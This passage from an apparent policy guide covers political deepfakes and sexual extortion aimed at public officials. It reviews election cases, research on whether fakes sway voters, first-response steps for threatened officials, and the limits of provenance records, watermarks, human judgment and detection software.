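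The best-known case of a candidate leaving a race is less clear than retellings suggest. Muharrem İnce, the leader of a small Turkish party, withdrew from the presidential election on 11 May 2023, three days before the vote. Sexual images said to show him had been circulating online, along with claims that he had taken money to run. He called this character assassination and said someone had put his face on footage from an Israeli pornographic site. Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, the main opposition candidate, accused Russia of spreading fakes in the campaign. The Kremlin denied the accusation.

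The claim that the material was a deepfake rests largely on İnce's own account, and nobody has publicly established who made it or how. Opposition supporters had also been urging him for weeks to withdraw so as not to split the vote against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and he said he did not want them to blame him if they lost. The smear may have caused his withdrawal or only affected its timing. His name stayed on the ballot, and he received about 0.4 per cent of the vote.

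Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss buying votes. Both denied it, and fact-checkers found signs of AI generation. The recording came out during the legally required quiet period before voting, which made it harder to answer. Šimečka's party finished second, about five percentage points behind Robert Fico's Smer. The evidence that the recording was fake is stronger than the evidence that it affected the result.

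Many commentators concluded that a deepfake recording had swung Slovakia's election. De Nadal and Jančárik dispute this in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), noting that many Slovak voters already distrusted the media and public institutions, and that prominent politicians had long spread false claims of their own. The surprise on election night came mostly from exit polls that had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. People answer exit polls after they have voted, so the recording is a poor explanation for that error. It might still have changed some votes, but no one measured how many.

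### State campaigns and mixed releases

Stephan describes a pornographic video that appeared before the 2016 American election and falsely claimed to show Hillary Clinton. It was traced to an account that Reddit later identified as belonging to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran covert social media campaigns. A copy on a pornographic site had 250,000 views. Svitlana Zalishchuk, a Ukrainian member of parliament, became a target in 2014, just after she spoke at the United Nations about the war's effect on women. Months later, a journalist asked her whether she had run naked through Kyiv. Investigators suspected a Russian source in her case but did not prove it.

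More recent campaigns have a better-documented link to a state. In 2025 VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, published an analysis of 77 operations by the Russian network Storm-1516. The network used invented witnesses, AI-made material and imitation news sites to accuse politicians of corruption and sexual misconduct. In December 2025 the German government publicly blamed Russia for the network's attempts to influence that year's federal election. An invented witness can damage a minister without a faked image of her, so checking a video for signs of AI does not settle whether its story is true.

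Forgers can also hide an altered document among genuine ones. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documented a case in *Tainted Leaks* (2017). Hackers had broken into the email of David Satter, an American journalist critical of the Kremlin, and a pro-Russian group calling itself CyberBerkut published some of his documents. One was a real report on a programme that paid for journalism about Russia, altered to make the programme look much larger and appear to pay for articles by Russian opposition figures. Citizen Lab could see the changes because Satter still had the original. The hackers had used the same methods against more than 200 people in 39 countries. Citizen Lab found overlaps with earlier operations attributed to Russia but no conclusive proof of who was behind this one.

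A release that mixes real and forged documents is harder to answer than a wholly false one. Journalists can confirm that most of it is real, which makes the false page look real too and prevents a ministry from calling the whole collection a forgery. Disputing one page also means discussing the rest, which may itself be embarrassing. When someone steals an official's mailbox, the office should preserve an untouched copy, because it may otherwise be unable to show which page has changed.

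### Whether such fakes change opinions

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, reports two experiments on how people respond to a fake that no one corrects, run with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. Some participants saw a deepfake of an invented scandal involving Elizabeth Warren, who had sought that year's Democratic presidential nomination, in a mock news feed. Others got the same story as audio, text or a comedy-style impersonation. According to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary by Lucas's university, WashU, the video deceived 42 per cent, the audio 44 per cent and the text 42 per cent, differences that were not statistically significant. The video lowered opinions of Warren only slightly more than the audio or text did, and not significantly more than an ordinary attack advertisement.

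Not all later studies find text as harmful as video. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fakes about sex, corruption and prejudice on 2,085 people. The videos substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for them, while text alone did not. Cheapfakes did as much harm as deepfakes. Journalists' corrections, covered under public statements, reduced the damage.

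PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain-text misinformation* describes an experiment using fake stories about two Irish party leaders. In the first study, 6 per cent of participants remembered the false event as real after reading about it, compared with 14 per cent after a homemade audio or video deepfake and 25 per cent after a higher-quality one from a paid service. The paid version reduced willingness to vote for Simon Harris by 23 per cent, less than the 31 per cent reduction from a less polished, audio-only fake. The fakes of Mary Lou McDonald had no effect on voting intentions.

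A fake can do harm even if people don't believe it. In an American and Dutch experiment with more than 3,000 adults, politicians' reputations fell even when viewers realised the video was false, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who attacked the US Capitol. *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes?*, by Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, describes a Dutch experiment with 278 people in which a deepfake lowered opinions of the politician but not of the politician's party. A party may therefore see little reason to help a member whose reputation is suffering.

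In the study with invented politicians, sexually explicit fakes lowered ratings of trustworthiness, competence and leadership, as well as willingness to vote for the person shown. The effect was larger for men than for women, although nearly all the real targets are women. Participants knew nothing else about these politicians, so one picture may have affected their judgement more than it would for a minister whom voters have watched for ten years. This limitation matters less for a new councillor or a little-known judge, because a fake may be the first thing many people see about them.

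In their second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked participants to tell deepfakes from real clips. While 89 per cent identified a fake in which Donald Trump announced his resignation, only 21 per cent spotted one in which Clinton made an unremarkable point about a tax plan. People also tended to reject real footage that embarrassed their own side. Half of the Republicans accepted a genuine recording of Barack Obama speaking privately to the Russian president, compared with a fifth of the Democrats. Elected politicians can expect some of that loyalty when a fake appears, but judges and civil servants have no party supporters to supply it. A forged memo about a routine decision may also raise fewer doubts than a sensational video.

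## Preparing for a threat and handling its first days

An office has to respond publicly once a fake is published, but when the threat is private, one frightened person has a few hours or days to decide whether to tell anyone. That decision depends largely on what the institution did beforehand.

The steps below are in order. The evidence for a step is strong if many real cases support the step, weak if only a few cases or testimony do, and absent if the step rests on reasoning alone.

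| Step | Evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Make it safe to tell the employer | Weak | The history of security vetting, and a few refusals |
| Open one reporting channel for all staff | Weak | Singapore's experience in 2024 |
| Name a police contact | Weak | Complaints from victims who had none |
| Share warnings between institutions | Weak | Similar emails reaching two governments days apart |
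| Hold drills | Absent | Reasoning |
| Take official portraits off the web | Against it | Public office requires a portrait |
| Do not pay | Strong | Many victims, though not officials |
| Do not reply | Weak | One costly reply, and the advice of police and victims |
| Keep the original message | Weak | What investigators have left to trace |
| Report within hours | Absent | Reasoning |
| Ask colleagues whether they received the same | Strong | Several campaigns exposed this way |
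| Tell family | Weak | Where leaked images usually go |
| Step back from the decision | Absent | Reasoning |

### Making it safe to tell

The history of American security vetting, the checks made before someone is trusted with government secrets, shows what can happen when telling an employer the truth is dangerous. In 1953 J. Edgar Hoover ordered the FBI to enforce a new programme that counted "sexual perversion" as adverse information about federal staff. Sarbin (1991), in *Homosexuality and Personnel Security*, a study for the Defense Department, notes that Hoover called homosexuals security risks without citing evidence. Agencies dismissed more than 600 people for "perversion" in 16 months, including some at the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture. The policy was meant to prevent blackmail, but it gave gay employees who kept their jobs a strong reason to fear exposure.

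Sarbin, a psychologist, looked for cases of the blackmail that the policy assumed. The research centre that later produced Herbig's count had records of 117 Americans who had spied, or tried to, since 1945. Six were gay, about 5 per cent, close to the 3 to 5 per cent of men that Sarbin cites as exclusively homosexual. None of the six was a target of blackmail, and five had volunteered to spy.

One of the six did claim that Soviet agents had coerced him. Raymond DeChamplain, an air force sergeant in Bangkok, was heavily in debt, and his co-workers already knew he was gay. He met a Soviet agent in 1967, offered to spy in 1971 and took $3,800. A CIA paper lists him with John Vassall as a case of homosexual compromise, but it reports the blackmail only as DeChamplain's claim after his arrest. Sarbin lists money as DeChamplain's main motive.

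Six people are too few to prove much, and these records, like Herbig's, leave out refusals. The director of the Defense Investigative Service told one story of a refusal, which Sarbin repeats. Foreign agents threatened to expose a woman as a lesbian unless she spied for them. She refused and reported them, which meant revealing her secret to the authorities herself.

Sarbin attributed a blackmailer's power to the penalties that follow disclosure. Someone ready to make a secret public has little to fear from a blackmailer, but the threat is serious for someone in a post where the conduct is forbidden. "Having a personal secret is what makes one vulnerable," he told the Los Angeles Times (1989), adding that this applied to any secret.

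US rules on security clearances for gay staff changed slowly. The National Security Agency began giving some gay staff access to its most sensitive material in 1988, and the CIA stopped treating homosexuality as sufficient grounds for refusal at about the same time, according to *Gays in the Foreign Service* (1992), from the American diplomats' association AFSA. In *Security Clearances*, Congress's auditors at the GAO reported finding no sign of sexual orientation as a criterion for civilian clearances since 1991, though they warned that people with bad experiences might not come forward. A presidential order in 1995 barred agencies from holding sexual orientation alone against anyone seeking access to secrets.

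The Security Executive Agent (2018), which sets American vetting rules, now tells the adjudicators who decide on clearances to weigh any hidden conduct that leaves a person open to pressure. Adjudicators may count in the person's favour a prompt, good-faith effort to correct a concealment before anyone confronts them with the facts, as well as steps taken to remove the vulnerability. An official who speaks up on the first evening is therefore better placed than one who waits until investigators arrive.

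Under the guidelines, adjudicators can still weigh the conduct itself, including conduct that was legal in the country where it happened but illegal in the United States. Someone who broke the law under coercion can cite the coercion in mitigation, but only if the pressure has ended.

This history supports a limited promise to officials with genuine secrets. If the secret is a lawful affair, a debt or an illness, the employer can promise not to punish it, which removes one of the largest parts of L, the loss from exposure. The employer can't control what a spouse or the voters will do. If the secret is a bribe, the employer can honestly promise only that coming forward will count in the official's favour.

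No one has directly compared agencies that made such a promise with agencies that did not. The decline in coercion in Herbig's figures supports the argument only weakly, because much of it came before the rules changed.

A ministry could put the promise on one page, stating what it will not punish, what it must investigate and who, other than the official's line manager, will read the report. The page should also rule out passing the report around the government, as Hoover did with Joseph Alsop's confession.

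### Channels, police and drills

In November 2024, extortion emails in Singapore reached ministers, ordinary public officers and shared agency mailboxes, and the reports all went to GovTech. A reporting channel open only to staff with security clearances would have excluded any clerk without clearance who opened a shared mailbox. Extortion letters sent the previous spring went to people's workplaces, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Extortionary Mails*, so post room staff also need the reporting number. Political advisers, contractors and the families of senior officials should have it too.

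Someone must also answer requests for help at night. The Revenge Porn Helpline, a British service for adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatened to share, found that about 60 per cent of enquiries to it and a sister service came outside office hours (Mortimer, *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*).

An official who rings a general police number may not get much help. Of 320 people who told the helpline in 2025 that they had already gone to the police, 244 (76 per cent) described a bad experience, such as an unsympathetic response, inaction or language that blamed them. People content with the police have less reason to ring a helpline, so the figure probably overstates the problem. *UK Safer Internet Centre Publishes Sextortion Report* (Thornton, 2024) summarises an earlier study of 127 victims of sexual extortion who contacted the same helpline. Only 24 per cent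 reported any police follow-up, and the cases led to one conviction.

A ministry can agree with the police in advance which officer will take its calls. It should not expect an arrest, but the contact is useful, mainly because police can connect reports from different institutions and because the official speaks to someone who already understands the problem.

Institutions can also warn each other. Hong Kong's legislators received the emails three days before Singapore's agencies did. A warning containing the text of the message and the picture, with the face removed, could have reached Singapore's staff before the emails did. Nobody has measured how much such warnings reduce payments, but they require few resources.

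Drills are the least tested of these preparations, although election offices already run exercises involving fakes. A ministry could run a useful one by handing a volunteer a printed mock threat at seven on a Friday evening and timing how long it takes to reach the duty officer, to reach the police contact, and to find someone else with the authority to sign the volunteer's papers. Finding that person will probably take longest. The drill doesn't need a realistic image, and making one of a staff member would itself be a form of abuse.

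### Taking photographs off the web

Removing photographs, as the public is often advised to do, does not protect officials from face-swapped images, because their office requires a public portrait and one portrait is enough to make a fake. If parliaments took down their members' photographs, voters would lose a way to recognise the people they elected, and newspapers would still have copies.

Singapore's police also advise people never to share provocative pictures of themselves online, which protects against threats that use real images but not against fakes. *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (2025) surveyed 1,953 young people, of whom 11.3 per cent had experienced sexual extortion. Two in five of those victims had been threatened with digitally altered material.

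An official does better to hide the friend list, the children's school and pictures of the house than to remove the portrait. In the gang cases that the British helpline sees, criminals copy a target's list of friends and followers and threaten to send the images to the people on it. A determined researcher will find some of this information anyway, but a gang working through a long list of names may not bother to look.

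### What happened to people who paid

The evidence about paying blackmailers comes almost entirely from victims who were not officials. Most were boys and young men who had sent real intimate pictures to someone they met online. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *An Analysis of Financial Sextortion Victim Posts Published on r/Sextortion* drew on more than 6,500 posts on a forum for victims. Of the victims who sent money, 93 per cent then faced another demand.

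Thorn's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), from an American child-protection charity, gives a much lower figure. It examined reports about minors from 2020 to 2023, and 27 per cent of the victims who mentioned paying described further demands. The earlier figure is inflated because people are more likely to post on a forum while the threats continue, while Thorn's may be too low because a short report can leave out what happened next. The true rate probably lies between them. *Sextortion* (Ray and Henry, 2024) reviewed 24 studies and also concluded that giving in often led to bigger demands, though the review includes the Canadian work.

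Paying criminals who extort companies does not reliably keep them quiet either. When British police seized the systems of LockBit, a ransomware gang, they found data from victims who had paid, according to The Record. Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect* reports that Max Smeets, who studied the seized records, compared 100 companies that paid with 100 that refused and found that the payers were more likely to appear in the press. Payment may not have caused the coverage, since companies with more to hide may have been both more willing to pay and more newsworthy.

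Refusal carries some risk. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and found that 17 per cent of victims knew the extorter had carried out a threat. The figure was 8 per cent when the victim knew the extorter only online and 33 per cent when they knew each other in person. Among the adults in the British study, 22 per cent had confirmed that someone shared their images and 54 per cent did not know whether anyone had. None of these figures separates those who paid from those who refused, so they don't show the chance of publication after a refusal (r) or how much refusing adds to the risk.

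The 8 per cent figure is for strangers who mostly wanted money, pictures or a meeting, so it is a poor guide to someone who wants a particular minister out of office or a particular permit signed.

An institution should settle its rule on payment before a threat arrives. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts on ransomware estimated that about 30 per cent of victims pay. They thought this share depended on victims' finances, backups, insurers and internal policies, and hardly at all on how well the criminals wrote. If the same holds for threats to individuals, the quality of the writing matters less than whether the recipient already knows the employer's rule on payment.

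### The first hours

Replying is risky even if the recipient doesn't pay. A bulk sender does not know which addresses work or which recipients are worried, and any reply reveals both. In Singapore, people who replied to the spring letters then received demands for money, and one of them paid. Britain's National Crime Agency advises victims to stop contact, block the sender and keep the evidence, including when the images are AI-generated.

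Blocking the sender makes sense when a stranger demands cash. If the sender wants an official act instead, later messages may show who is behind the threat, so the security officer should take over the account and let the police decide whether anyone replies.

The threatening message matters more to investigators than it used to. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) explains that a criminal once had to obtain an intimate image by talking to the victim, often on two platforms, and that conversation left traces. With a generated image, the criminal interacts with an AI service instead, and investigators can ask the service for payment records only once they have a suspect. The demand for money has changed little, but the threat may now be the first thing the criminal sends the victim.

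Forwarding an email usually strips out its headers, the lines that record which servers it passed through, so the official should leave the message where it is and let a technician export the complete file. A letter and its envelope should go into a separate bag for the police.

Reporting a threat quickly matters because extorters try to keep victims from stopping to think. Thorn found cases of countdowns and of threats to publish if the victim left the chat. A victim who has told someone no longer has to decide alone, though no study shows that reporting after two hours leads to a better outcome than reporting after two days.

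Asking colleagues whether they received a similar message has the best record of any step after a threat, since it exposed the campaigns in Singapore and Malaysia. Criminals reuse their material widely. Edwards and Hollely (2023), in *Online sextortion*, analysed more than 23,000 victims' reports and found the tactics "remarkably standardised". The security office should ask, so that the official does not have to describe the picture to colleagues. The picture may still be fake even if nobody else has received the message.

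Officials should tell their families about a threat early. In Thorn's earlier study, extorters usually threatened to publish widely, but the leaks that victims described mostly went to friends and relatives. A trusted person can also watch for the images so that the official does not have to keep searching, as respondents advised in the Revenge Porn Helpline's *What we learnt from our Sextortion survey*.

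Among the minors' reports that described effects on the victim, one in six mentioned thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Officials are older and may have more support, but someone should stay in touch with them through the first night and offer counselling. Under the American guidelines, adjudicators may not count counselling by itself against anyone.

The official should also step back from any decision the threat concerns. This removes the sender's reason to keep pressing, but the sender may have wanted a delay or a different decision-maker. The institution should therefore name the substitute in advance and keep the original deadline.

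### A deputy minister's week

Suppose the deputy energy minister from the earlier example receives a threat by email at 20:10 on a Tuesday. The message, sent to her private account, contains a still of her in bed with a man, a link to a video and an instruction to approve the pipeline permit by noon on Friday. No reported message in the 2024 to 2026 campaigns asked for an official act, so the demand is the first sign that this threat is not part of a similar campaign.

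By 20:20 she has photographed the screen, and she has not clicked the link or replied to the message. She calls the duty number, and the officer asks what arrived, what the sender wants and whether she feels safe. The officer doesn't need to know yet whether the video is real, because the next steps are the same either way.

At 21:00 the duty officer calls the police contact and the head of the ministry, telling the head only that the official is stepping back from the permit. At 21:30 the official tells her husband. By 22:00 the officer has checked the ministry's log for the same wording and picture and asked three other ministries whether they have seen them. There is no match, so everyone proceeds as if the sender targeted her specifically.

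At 08:00 on Wednesday the substitute named in the ministry's plan takes over the permit decision, which is still due on Friday. He learns that someone has tried to interfere, but not which outcome they wanted. If he knew, he might refuse the permit to prove his independence, and a rival of the pipeline company could have sent the threat to provoke that refusal. Another official reads the file and records which way the deputy minister was leaning before Tuesday, in case anyone later says that the threat worked.

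At 10:00 a technician exports the email with its headers while a detective watches. By noon, specialists are examining the still, and the press office has a short statement ready in case the video appears.

On Thursday at 18:00 the sender writes again, saying this is her last chance. The security officer, who now monitors the account, saves the message and passes it to the police. A colleague she trusts calls her that evening. On Friday the substitute decides on the merits. If the video comes out that afternoon, the ministry can show that the threat came first and that she had no part in the decision.

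She could easily have made her week worse by writing back on Tuesday night to ask who was there. The sender would then have known that the address worked and that she was frightened, and could have offered her another day. By Thursday she would have had to explain a private correspondence with a blackmailer as well as a video.

She might also have told no one, like one in seven of the young victims in Thorn's survey. A deputy minister may feel she has more to lose than they did. The permit would have stayed with her, and a colleague who noticed her hesitating would have had no reason to ask why.

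The office could have failed her too. If the duty officer had begun by asking whether the man in the picture was her lover, then suspended her access and told the minister's political staff, she would have lost much of what she feared losing without the sender publishing anything. The next official to receive such a message would probably have heard how she was treated, and would have had good reason to keep quiet.

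## Establishing whether the material is fake

The duty officer could protect the deputy minister on Tuesday night without knowing whether the video was real, but the specialists who get the still on Wednesday have to find out. They should look for the picture the forger started from, compare the file with what other people received, check the story against records of where the official was, and then examine the file itself. They should run detection software last. It gives an answer in seconds, but it is wrong too often to be relied on without other evidence, and an examiner who has already seen "92 per cent fake" will find it hard to weigh that evidence fairly.

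### The source and the other copies

A picture made by pasting a face onto a body has two source pictures, and often both are on the web. A reverse image search, which returns pictures similar to a given one, may find them. The examiner should search for the face and the background separately, because they usually come from different places. If the same bedroom turns up with a different man in the bed, anyone can compare the two pictures without relying on an expert. Leftover marks, such as the iQIYI logo in one of the Hong Kong pictures, can also point to the source.

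A scene generated from a written description has no original, but some video generators start from a photograph. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of AI-generated speeches and interviews, includes clips made this way. The photograph used for such a clip may still be online, and the first frame will closely resemble it.

Uploading a whole intimate picture to a search engine or chatbot gives a company a copy, so the examiner should upload only a crop of the headboard, the wallpaper or the face. Cropping also lets the examiner show several colleagues a background detail without circulating the intimate picture. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum whose members examine suspect pictures together, suggests that groups may for now be able to detect fakes that individuals cannot.

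If the original can't be found, the examiner should compare the file with other recipients' copies, as Singapore and the Malaysian politicians did. Two pictures with identical bedding but different faces are almost as good evidence of fakery as the original would be. Finding no match means little, because the sender may have varied the scene.

### Where the official was

If the material includes a date or a place, investigators can check it against travel bookings, hotel bills, the phone company's data, building entry logs, drivers' logs and the minutes of meetings. Entry logs and phone data show where a pass or a phone was, not necessarily where the official was, and a diary shows only what someone planned. Minutes are stronger evidence if several people remember the official being in the room. Records that someone else keeps are more reliable than the official's own, which she could have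 changed.

A conflict between a recording and the official's known movements is much stronger evidence than a match. If a film is said to show her in a Vienna hotel on a night when she was chairing a meeting in Lisbon, something about the film is false, though it may only be the date. If she was in Vienna, the film could still be fake, since a forger can pick the night from a published diary. For a recorded phone call, the phone companies can say whether the two numbers were connected. When a recording involves two people, as the Slovak one did in 2023, a forger has to fit both people's movements.

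Many intimate fakes are undated. The examiner can then use details such as a haircut, a wedding ring or the phone on the bedside table to narrow down when the scene supposedly took place. If the official has a scar or tattoo that the material doesn't show, that may settle whether it is fake. The official should never have to prove this to colleagues, since a doctor can examine the official and confirm the mark in a one-sentence statement.

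Building systems often overwrite footage and logs quickly, so the duty officer should ask the people who run them on the first evening, before anyone knows which date matters, to keep everything. The examiner should then ask them only narrow questions, such as whether the official entered the building on the night of 14 March, and not request the full log, because a complete record of an official's movements would be useful to another blackmailer.

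The records may also show that she was there. She can then say so privately, and the question becomes whether someone staged, cut or miscaptioned a real event. Nobody has measured how often such records settle a case, so the argument for checking them early rests on reasoning.

### Signed records and watermarks

The examiner needs the file as it arrived, because copying, screenshots and messaging apps all strip information from it. Ordinary metadata, such as the date and the camera model, can only provide leads, since anyone can edit it.

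A provenance record is harder to fake. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose records are called Content Credentials. When a camera that supports the standard takes a photograph, it calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. It lists the hash with the device, the time and other details, and signs the list with a secret key. An editing program can add its own signed entry. To check the file, software recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks up who issued the signer's certificate. Issuers who meet C2PA's requirements can join its trust list, and a separate list covers services that certify the time of signing (C2PA, 2025).

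A valid provenance record proves that the holder of a listed certificate signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. A hidden camera could still correctly sign footage of a staged bribe, so the record does not prove that the events shown were genuine.

The signature is also only as reliable as the device that creates it. In 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6 III camera could sign images fraudulently. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the company paused the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. Some checking sites still accepted the false images after the revocation, according to heise online's *Photo news*. An examiner who relies on a valid signature should therefore check it with more than one tool and ask the manufacturer whether it has revoked the certificate.

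A missing provenance record doesn't show whether an image or video is fake, because most cameras never make one and files lose them easily. The Decoder found that a video from OpenAI's Sora generator kept its record when downloaded with the site's own button but lost it when saved through the browser's menu. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, describes an image that passed OpenAI's own checker but had no record after he uploaded it to ChatGPT.

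Social media platforms have promised to read these records and label AI content, and tests have found that they often don't:

| Test | What the testers posted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | An AI video on eight platforms | One platform added a warning, inside the video's description |
| Indicator, first audit | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 correctly labelled |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images |

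The Washington Post ran the first test, and Indicator, a site that investigates online deception, ran the others. The March audit used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all mark what they generate, so the platforms should have found these cases easy. One reason for the failures, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, is that Pinterest picked up OpenAI's version of the record but not Google's. If a fake of an official circulates without an "AI" label, she can tell her employer that the missing label is not evidence that the material is real.

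A missing provenance record is informative only where one would be expected. In January 2025 the US Department of Defense published an information sheet urging organisations to start preparing to use Content Credentials, and not only for photojournalism. If a ministry signs every official video, an unsigned video of a supposed official statement by the minister looks suspicious. A missing signature would not help a deputy minister challenge a supposed secret film, because no one expects such a film to be signed.

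A watermark is a pattern that a generator adds to a picture or sound, too faint for people to notice but detectable by software. Google's SynthID is the best known. Because the mark is in the content, it can survive some kinds of copying that remove a signed record. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, point out that watermarks and signed records both depend on generators taking part voluntarily and do nothing about the unmarked material already in circulation. A forger can choose a tool that adds no mark. A watermark or a record naming an AI generator is strong evidence that AI made or changed the file, though a real photograph retouched with an AI tool may also carry one.

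### What people can see and hear

Colleagues' opinions about whether a picture looks real are worth very little. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5 per cent. The margin of error ran from 48.9 to 62.1 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces and found an accuracy of 56.1 per cent, which was better than chance, but the difference between the two results doesn't matter to an examiner. In the 2024 experiment behind CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, nearly 1,300 people averaged 51.2 per cent and did worse with foreign languages, so a native speaker should listen to any recording.

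New generators have made fakes harder to spot by eye. Shykula and colleagues showed silent five-second clips to an estimated 118 student volunteers. The viewers called 52.6 per cent of the AI videos fake, but also 24.0 per cent of the real ones, so a verdict of "fake" was weak evidence, about twice as likely for an AI clip as for a real one. For clips that one generator had made from a real starting frame, the figure was 25.2 per cent, hardly more than for real footage, so the viewers' verdicts were almost no help in identifying them. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a review of nine studies of faces, also reports that unaided viewers perform near chance on high-quality fakes.

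Forged receipts and photographs of objects are no easier to detect. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested 136 people on the kind of photographs that litigants submit in civil disputes, such as pictures of dented cars and invoices. The participants' average accuracy was 64.8 per cent, but they did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators.

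Knowing the face may not help either. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), a study of 24 viewers, accuracy fell to 23 per cent on deepfakes of familiar people. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports a similar problem with still images. These studies do not rule out that a spouse or long-time colleague would notice something, since knowing someone well is different from recognising a celebrity. But a good forgery would also look just like the person, so a close resemblance does not show that the material is real.

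Ordinary viewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether a video is fake. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly identified 79 per cent of real videos and 72 per cent of deepfakes, and were equally confident about both.

Training people to spot fakes helps a little. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 American intelligence analysts before and after a 30-minute lesson on the typical faults of AI images. The analysts scored 72 per cent before the lesson and 9 points higher after it (uncertainty range 2.7 to 15.4), mostly because they mistook fewer real photographs for fakes. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a study of 184 people, the trained group scored 2.8 points higher than the untrained group but got worse at recognising real faces.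 Staff trained only on fakes may therefore come to distrust genuine material too.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* that people with an exceptional natural ability to remember faces are better than others at spotting synthetic ones. Some police forces employ such people.

A forensic laboratory's usual methods may not show whether a recording is synthetic. When someone disputes a recording, a voice examiner compares it with genuine speech by the official and calculates a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the similarities are if the same person spoke in both recordings than if different people did. A good clone of the official's voice can score high because the test measures how closely the voices match, not whether a person was speaking.

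Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, tested two of the three examiners who then did such work routinely in the Czech Republic. One of them put 20 Czech recordings through the usual procedure, knowing that some were synthetic. Four genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388. Four fakes from an older program all scored below 1, and the examiner suspected every one. Of four fakes from a commercial service of 2024, two scored 32.7 and 14.9, well within the genuine range, and the examiner did not suspect them. The examiner also missed three of the four recordings in which the commercial service had faked only one of four sentences, because the score covers the whole recording and the genuine sentences raise it.

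The two examiners also judged single sentences by ear. One got all 16 genuine Czech sentences right but caught only 4 of 16 from the commercial clones. The other caught all 16 cloned sentences but called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic. They made 46 errors in total, none with high certainty, which suggests that a professional's stated doubt is more informative than an ordinary viewer's. With only two examiners, the study can show that such mistakes happen but not how often. An office that gets a voice report should ask for separate conclusions on who is speaking and whether the speech is synthetic.

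### How detection software fails

Developers train a detector by giving a program thousands of files labelled real or fake and adjusting it until its scores separate the two groups. The program may use any difference between them, even an irrelevant one. If the fakes were saved with heavier compression than the real files, for instance, it can score well by measuring compression. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites evidence that such shortcuts explain much of the apparent progress in detection, and notes that results on standard test sets keep rising while results on fakes in circulation do not rise with them.

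A new generator leaves different traces from the ones in the detection software's training files. Compression and resizing, which social media platforms apply to almost everything, remove some of the remaining traces. A short clip also gives the software less to analyze.

Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. They measured each detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine file. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 100. On a recent collection of face swaps and animated faces, the nine detectors had AUCs between 76 and 94. On videos from generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, their AUCs were between 44 and 70.

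Retraining the best detector on clips from a single new generator raised its AUC on Google's Veo 3.1 from 77 to 96, but its AUC on Kling 3.0 stayed at about 70. Training on clips from two other generators brought no overall gain. A ministry buying a detector should ask when the vendor last retrained it and on which generators, and expect the answer to go out of date within months.

The best-known early test of detectors on fakes in circulation was Deepfake-Eval-2024, which used deepfakes shared on social media in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost about half their AUC, and no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy.

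A later test, *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to an official's situation. It used 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents, most of them fake, but including genuine images that people had wrongly called deepfakes. It compared each tool with a rule that labels everything fake, which scores 86 per cent on the images and 82 per cent on the videos. Four of the nine commercial image tools beat that rule, and none of the three video tools did. Three detectors from a US defence research programme passed between 82 and 99 per cent of the fake images as genuine, although their developers had designed them for older kinds of fake.

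The best image tool, Reality Defender, reached 94 per cent accuracy. The published totals imply that it missed 11 of 199 fakes and wrongly flagged 4 of 32 genuine images. On video, Hive missed 66 per cent of the fakes. AI or Not missed 17 per cent, but it also seems to have flagged 19 of the 32 genuine videos, so its verdict would be weak evidence for an official trying to show that a video of her is fake.

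Further blurring or compression made little difference in this test, probably because social media had already processed the files. The result is a reason for caution about laboratory tests on clean files, and it does not show that compression is harmless.

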